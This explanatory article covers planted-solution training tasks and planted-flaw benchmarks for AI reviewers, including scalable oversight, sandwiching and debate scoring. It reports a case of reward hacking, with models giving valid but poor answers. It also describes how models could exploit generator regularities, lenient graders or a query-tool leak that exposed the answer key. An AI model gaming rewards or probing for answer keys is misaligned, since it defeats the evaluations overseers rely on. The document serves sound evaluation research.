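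Both papers conclude that training on more varied tasks improves performance on unfamiliar ones, but their evidence is weak. In one, the average was 53.0 after training on three tasks, 52.9 on five, 53.1 on seven and 53.6 on all ten. RLVE tests the claim better because Zeng and colleagues held 50 environments out of training. Accuracy on these rose for all four models as the number of training environments grew from 1 to 4, 16 and 256.

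They then took a model with 1.5 billion parameters, which its developers had already trained on 136,000 problems until it stopped improving, and trained it on all 400 environments. About 1,100 hours of this training on H100 chips raised its average score on six benchmarks in mathematics, coding and logic by 3.37 points, while 3,600 more hours on the original problems added only 0.49. None of these experiments trained a model with more than 14 billion parameters, so they don't show how much such tasks would help the strongest current models. They also don't isolate the effect of planting, because each collection mixes planted tasks with solver-graded ones.

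### When a hard problem makes an easy task

The calculations below are inferences from the theory of planted problems about the design of such tasks. They are not findings from these papers.

Suppose a developer wants a task that is hard to solve but easy to grade, and plants a clique of k = 20 vertices in a coin-toss graph with n = 1,000. The largest accidental clique usually has 15 vertices, and the expected number of accidental 20-cliques is about 2 × 10^-16. The planted clique is therefore almost certain to be the only one of its size, apart from near copies that share most of its vertices. Its size is also below √n, which is about 32, so the task is in the hard regime.

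A program can still find the planted clique quickly by using small cliques as starting points. The graph contains about 6.5 × 10^8 cliques of four vertices, and 4,845 of these lie inside the planted clique. A program that tries the four-vertex cliques in random order needs about 134,000 attempts on average to find one inside the planted clique. Those four vertices have about 77 common neighbours, including the other 16 members of the clique, and finding 16 mutually connected vertices among 77 is easy. The search should take minutes at most on a laptop. The planted clique conjecture describes how running time grows as n increases, and it does not imply that any particular graph is hard.

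A much larger graph would be hard for a program, but it would not fit in a prompt. Even the 1,000-vertex graph has about 250,000 edges, while NP-Engine's training setup limits prompts to 20,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). Its largest clique instances have 20 vertices, so a program can check all of the roughly one million subsets. These tasks are difficult for a model mainly because it has to search without running a program and keep track of its work, not because planted clique is hard in large graphs.

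It therefore matters whether the model can run code. Zeng and colleagues don't allow code because they want to teach the reasoning that a program would replace. If the model has a code interpreter, the 1,000-vertex task mainly tests whether it can write a sensible search program. Noise-free XOR becomes even easier, because Gaussian elimination takes only a few lines of code.

Noisy parity problems are much harder for their length. About 600 samples, or 60,000 bits, are enough to determine the 100-bit secret with 25 percent noise from the previous section, but finding it takes trillions of elimination attempts. Such an instance is useless for training because the model would never earn a reward. It could still serve as a check on the setup. If a model solved it with little computation, the developer should suspect a leak in the generator or an error in the grader.

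### Shortcuts through the generator

Fresh instances keep a model from memorizing answers, but the model can still learn patterns in how the generator hides solutions. Reinforcement learning rewards any method that works across thousands of instances, including one that relies on these patterns. For example, a model could learn the majority vote that exploits the 4/7 bias in naively planted 3-SAT, unless the developer uses a balanced planting.

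Vertex degrees can similarly reveal a planted independent set. NP-Engine's test instances have 40 to 50 vertices, with 16 to 20 of them in the planted set. If a graph has 45 vertices and a planted set of 18, and the generator joins half of the allowed pairs, a member of the set has about 13.5 neighbours on average, compared with 22 for any other vertex. Choosing the vertices with the fewest neighbours then finds most of the planted set with little search. This is Kučera's degree method for planted clique, applied to a hidden group far larger than √n.

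RLVE's Sudoku puzzles have a less obvious regularity, because the generator makes every solution from one fixed solved grid by swapping rows, swapping columns and renaming digits. A 9 × 9 grid has about 1.2 × 10^12 symmetries of this kind, but there are about 6.7 × 10^21 completed grids. The generator's solutions are therefore closely related and cover only a tiny fraction of the possible grids, so a model might learn patterns that the rules of Sudoku do not require.

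Some leaks come from the order of the output rather than from probability. The Hamiltonian path generator creates the edges of the hidden route before the others, so the edge list would reveal the route if the program didn't shuffle it.

Tasks that ask whether a solution exists also need instances with no planted solution, or a model can get every one right by always answering yes. In the 1,000-vertex example, a developer can safely label a coin-toss graph "no 20-clique" without a proof, because accidental 20-cliques are very rare. But planting the clique adds about 95 edges on average, so a model that only counts edges would be right about 55 percent of the time. The developer can compare the model's score with that 55 percent, or give both kinds of graph the same number of edges.

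Testing the trained model on instances from a different generator can reveal shortcuts. At the instance sizes NP-Engine uses, an exact solver could provide answers for many ordinary random graphs. If the model does much worse on these than on planted graphs of similar difficulty, it has probably learned to exploit the planting.

### Grading answers that the generator did not plan

A problem can have correct answers other than the planted one. In about one in 50 of the 1,000-vertex graphs, some vertex outside the clique is joined to at least 19 of its 20 members. Swapping that vertex in gives a second 20-clique, which a grader that compares answers with the planted clique would wrongly reject. Planting errors to test reviewers creates the same problem, because a reviewer may find a real error that nobody planted. RLVE's graders avoid this problem by checking answers against the puzzle's rules.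 A Sudoku grader must also check that the given digits are unchanged, or the model could submit the same memorized grid every time.

In optimization tasks, the planted answer may not be the best one. If a coin toss decides each edge of a 20-vertex graph, the graph contains on average about 76 cliques of four vertices and 15 of five, so a planted clique of four would rarely be the largest. The generator has to add fewer edges or plant a larger clique. When the reference answer comes from a heuristic solver instead, the model may also find a better one, but it earns no extra reward for doing so if the grader caps the reward at the solver's level.

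Rewarding every valid answer equally creates the opposite problem. Li and colleagues report that this led to reward hacking early in training, because valid solutions are easy to find. For example, a tour through 50 cities is valid if it visits each city once and returns to the start, however long it is. With a right-or-wrong reward, the model gave valid answers 86.6 percent of the time, but their quality score was only 17.8 percent, compared with 46.6 percent when the reward depended on quality.

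## Testing AI reviewers with planted flaws

Planted answers let developers grade and reward a model that solves problems. To grade a reviewer, researchers instead plant an error in work they believe is sound, such as a program or a research paper, and record what they changed. A human or an AI model then reviews the altered work, and the researchers check whether the review points out the error.

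Planting flaws gives researchers an answer key. Without one, they would have to compare AI reviews with human ones, but Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) note in *FLAWS* that expert reviewers in controlled studies missed major errors and still recommended acceptance.

### Scalable oversight and sandwiching

Planted-flaw tests belong to research on scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems whose work the supervisor cannot fully check. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier experimental design called sandwiching. Researchers choose a task on which a model does better than unassisted non-experts but worse than experts. Non-experts then work with the model, and researchers check their answers against the experts'. Samuel Bowman and colleagues tried this in 2022 with multiple-choice questions. People who could talk to a model did better than the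 model alone or people without it.

Sandwiching needs experts who know more than the model. Planting a flaw takes less expertise, because the experimenter already knows what changed and doesn't have to find it. But someone still has to judge whether the original was sound and whether the change really harms it.

Researchers can also plant a false claim instead of a flaw in finished work. In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) tell an AI agent to argue for either the true or the false answer to a question, and a weaker judge assigns a probability to that answer. If the judge gives the true answer probability 0.8 when the agent argues for it, and the false answer 0.6 when the agent argues for that, the score is log 0.8 − log 0.6, or about 0.29. A higher score means the agent has a stronger incentive to argue for the true answer.

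The judge's accuracy would be a misleading measure, because a judge who believes every claim will usually be right if the agent is usually truthful, but provides no oversight. Under Sudhir and colleagues' measure, this judge scores log 1 − log 1 = 0. In their small demonstration with 100 school mathematics questions, debate between two agents scored higher than the other methods they tested.

### Inserted bugs in code

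OpenAI used planted flaws to train AI reviewers as well as test them. For *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into programs that ChatGPT had written, and to describe each bug as if they had caught it in code review. They asked the contractors to check that an existing critic model missed each bug at least once in three tries.

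The contractors then rated several critiques of the altered program, and OpenAI used the ratings to train CriticGPT, a critic model based on GPT-4. Raters agreed with one another more often when they had a description of a known bug. CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught substantially more inserted bugs than human reviewers, who spent a median of about 50 minutes on each program. But both models also reported more trivial or imaginary problems than the human reviewers did.

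### Errors in research papers

In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. His first set was too easy, so he began deleting text as well as altering it. In one paper, he removed the sentence explaining how the study calculated its main measure. The best system, GPT-5.5, caught 71 errors, and the worst, a commercial tool, caught 30. Together, the systems caught 93.

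The seven errors that every system missed were deletions, such as the removal of one paper's statement that it reported all measures and exclusions. A reviewer can notice such a gap only by knowing what a paper should contain. By contrast, the flaws in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) include numbers in the abstract that conflict with a table, which a reviewer can find by comparing two passages.

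*FLAWS* contains 713 errors that Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT 5 inserted into machine learning papers, each meant to invalidate a central claim. The reviewing model lists the passages most likely to contain an error. GPT 5 did best of the five models tested, all from 2025, and its top ten passages included the one with the inserted error 39.1 percent of the time.

In *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) test a narrower skill. They reconstruct an experiment plan from a published machine learning paper, and a language model adds one methodological flaw, such as tuning a method on the test data. The typical plan has about 1,050 words, and the typical edit changes 2 percent of the text. The reviewer sees both plans and must pick the sounder one. It does this twice, with the order swapped, and gets credit only if it picks the original both times. Random guessing achieves this 25 percent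 of the time.

Claude Opus 5 scored 77.9 percent on 1,858 pairs. Presentation order affected many models. Claude Opus 4.6 picked the original in about 66 percent of single comparisons, but it picked the original in both orders for only 43 percent of the pairs.

A reviewer can also pick the right plan for the wrong reason, so Ebadian and colleagues examined 8,781 cases in which a model was right in only one order. Another model checked whether the reviewer's reasoning identified the changed element, its new state and how the change does harm. The reasoning identified all three in 85.5 percent of the cases, so most of these answers were not lucky guesses.

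When models chose the flawed plan, they had often noticed the altered detail but accepted it because it looked like standard practice or seemed more precise. On a set of difficult pairs, the two models tested did better when told that one plan contained a flaw.

Real reviewers seldom have an unaltered copy for comparison. When models rated each plan separately, Opus 5 rated the original higher than the altered version 68.8 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Every model scored 4 to 19 percentage points lower this way than in direct comparisons.

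### A blinded audit of clinical models

In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) planted flaws in models that predict stroke patients' outcomes. They trained eight models on data from a large trial and made three flawed copies of each. One copy underestimated the risk for a particular subgroup, one reversed the effect of a known risk factor, and one had a sudden jump in risk at an arbitrary age, blood pressure or delay before treatment. The subgroup and jump flaws changed the log-odds by 1, enough to lower a predicted risk from 50 percent to 27 percent.

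GPT-6 Astra audited each of the 32 models three times. It could submit data for invented patients and see the predictions, but could not look inside the models. Liu and Yang also wrote an ordinary script to search for the flaws.

| Planted flaw | Audits in which GPT-6 Astra found it | Models in which the script found it |
|---|---|---|
| Risk too low in a subgroup | 24 of 24 | 8 of 8 |
| Reversed risk factor | 21 of 24 | 8 of 8 |
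| Sudden jump in risk | 24 of 24 | 8 of 8 |
| All | 69 of 72 | 24 of 24 |

The three misses were all on one model, which had the smallest reversed effect. Since the three audits of each model always agreed, the effective sample size is 24 flawed models rather than 72 independent trials, and the 95 percent confidence interval is 80 to 99 percent.

Before the first audit, Liu and Yang stored the key and the judging rules in a private repository that recorded every change. They also found and closed a leak in the query tool, whose error messages would have exposed the layer of code that added the flaws. They later read the auditor's tool calls and found no attempt to look inside the tool or the model.

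The comparison with the script is uneven because the script's authors knew the three kinds of flaw and gave it a list of established risk factors. GPT-6 Astra had no such list, and its prompt did not mention planted flaws. But the prompt named the same three kinds of problem, so the audit does not show what the model would find without that guidance.

### Why false alarms are hard to count

GPT-6 Astra also reported many other problems. A program could check 1,089 of its reports against the models, and 60 percent failed the check that Liu and Yang had set in advance. Most of the failures described real jumps in risk that were smaller than the check required. In a later analysis, Liu and Yang could not find the reported problem at all for 15 percent of these 1,089 reports.

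The auditor listed an average of 17.3 problems per audit for the clean models and 10.0 for the flawed ones. It reported at least one problem in 21 of 24 audits of clean models, so a user who rejected every model with a reported problem would reject nearly all the clean ones. The order of the list helps only partly. The auditor listed the planted flaw first in 68 of the 69 audits where it found the flaw, but on the clean models, the first problem passed the check in only 6 audits.

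These "clean" models may still have real defects. In planted clique, a null graph almost certainly contains no large clique, but nobody can guarantee that a published paper is free of errors. A reviewer who finds an unplanted error gets no credit and may lose marks for a false alarm. Xi and colleagues reduce this risk by starting from peer-reviewed papers.

Litvak did not measure false alarms. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on his ten papers, about seven for every planted error it caught, and nobody checked how many of the other comments were right. Counting only the planted errors caught favours reviewers that make more comments. McAleese and colleagues found that critics that invented more bugs also caught more real ones.

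The answer key can also be wrong. An estimated 86 percent of Ebadian and colleagues' benchmark is valid, based on checks of 210 pairs by people with graduate training in machine learning. These validators accepted only 66 percent of the checked pairs that three strong models had all failed, so some of the models' apparent mistakes are probably mistakes in the benchmark.

### Finding a flaw and certifying that there is none

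Finding a flaw is like recovery, and certifying that a piece of work has no flaw is like refutation, so a reviewer that can find flaws can't necessarily certify that there are none.

Suppose 30 of 100 papers contain a serious error, and a reviewer catches 71 percent of these errors and raises no false alarms. The reviewer passes the 70 sound papers and about nine flawed ones. Passing review therefore lowers a paper's chance of containing an error from 30 percent to 11 percent, but does not certify that the paper is sound. The 11 percent figure holds only if the reviewer catches natural errors as often as planted ones.

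The analogy is loose because a program can check a proposed clique quickly, while confirming a reported flaw may take an expert or a new experiment. There is also no complete definition of what can be wrong with a paper. Certifying that a flaw is absent is more realistic when the flaw is narrowly defined. For example, Liu and Yang's script calculates the average effect of every risk factor on its list, so if it finds no reversal, none of those factors has a reversed average effect on the data it used.

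### From planted to natural flaws

A score on planted flaws measures how well a reviewer detects the kinds of flaw that someone chose to plant. McAleese and colleagues say that their inserted bugs differ considerably from the errors that models make naturally, so they also used a second test set of bugs that ChatGPT had made by itself and a human rater had caught. The inserted bugs were more severe on average and harder for people to spot. But the second set is also biased, because it leaves out the bugs that everyone missed.

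A reviewer's score also depends on the mix of errors. A reviewer that catches 90 percent of altered statements and 20 percent of omissions would score 55 percent on a test with equal numbers of each, but would catch only 34 percent of errors in papers where four out of five are omissions. Litvak spread his planted errors evenly across categories, and nobody knows the mix in real papers. He suggests estimating it from the catch rates. If reviewers catch 10 percent of the planted errors of some kind, each natural error of that kind they find would count as ten. This fails for errors that no system catches.

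McAleese and colleagues found that critics trained with inserted bugs were better at finding ChatGPT's own bugs than critics trained on ordinary ChatGPT data. This is some evidence that training on planted flaws helps reviewers find natural ones, but it doesn't show that a reviewer's score on planted flaws predicts its score on natural ones.

Having models write planted flaws is one way to make them more natural. McAleese and colleagues suggest training models to insert errors like the ones the models make themselves. Models can also produce many flaws, but people still need to check them. When Recchia and colleagues asked GPT-4 to corrupt 187 worked solutions, mostly in mathematics and science, only 95 passed manual review, partly because some of the original solutions had problems. Model-written flaws may also leave out the kinds of error that models tend to overlook, which would make a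 model reviewer look better than it is.

Planting should also leave no trace except the flaw itself. McAleese and colleagues tested this by training models to tell altered code from unaltered code. Small models did poorly, but larger ones did better. Sealing the answer key stops researchers from adjusting the answers after seeing the reviews, but it does not make the flaws more realistic.

Recchia and colleagues argue that research on oversight needs difficult problems with both correct and flawed solutions, with the errors confirmed by experts. They provide five such datasets, covering medicine, mathematics, science, coding and the constructed language Lojban. Some of the flaws are planted. In the science set, GPT-4 drafted misleading solutions and experts revised most of them to make the errors harder to spot. The medical set uses mistakes GPT-4 made without being asked to.

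These tests score two skills separately: judging whether a solution is flawed, and naming the error. On the science set, GPT-4o was about as good as the best models at judging whether a solution was flawed, but much worse at naming the error. When human experts reviewed flawed arguments about whether a program worked, their account of the error matched the reference 60 percent of the time if the argument's conclusion was wrong, but only 26 percent if it was right. Planted flaws that change the final answer may therefore be easier to find than natural flaws that don't.

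Natural errors make a more realistic test, but their answer key is less certain. For 97 of the 319 medical questions, neither reviewing clinician chose the official answer. Recchia and colleagues excluded these questions from their results because they could not tell whether the clinicians or the official answers were wrong.
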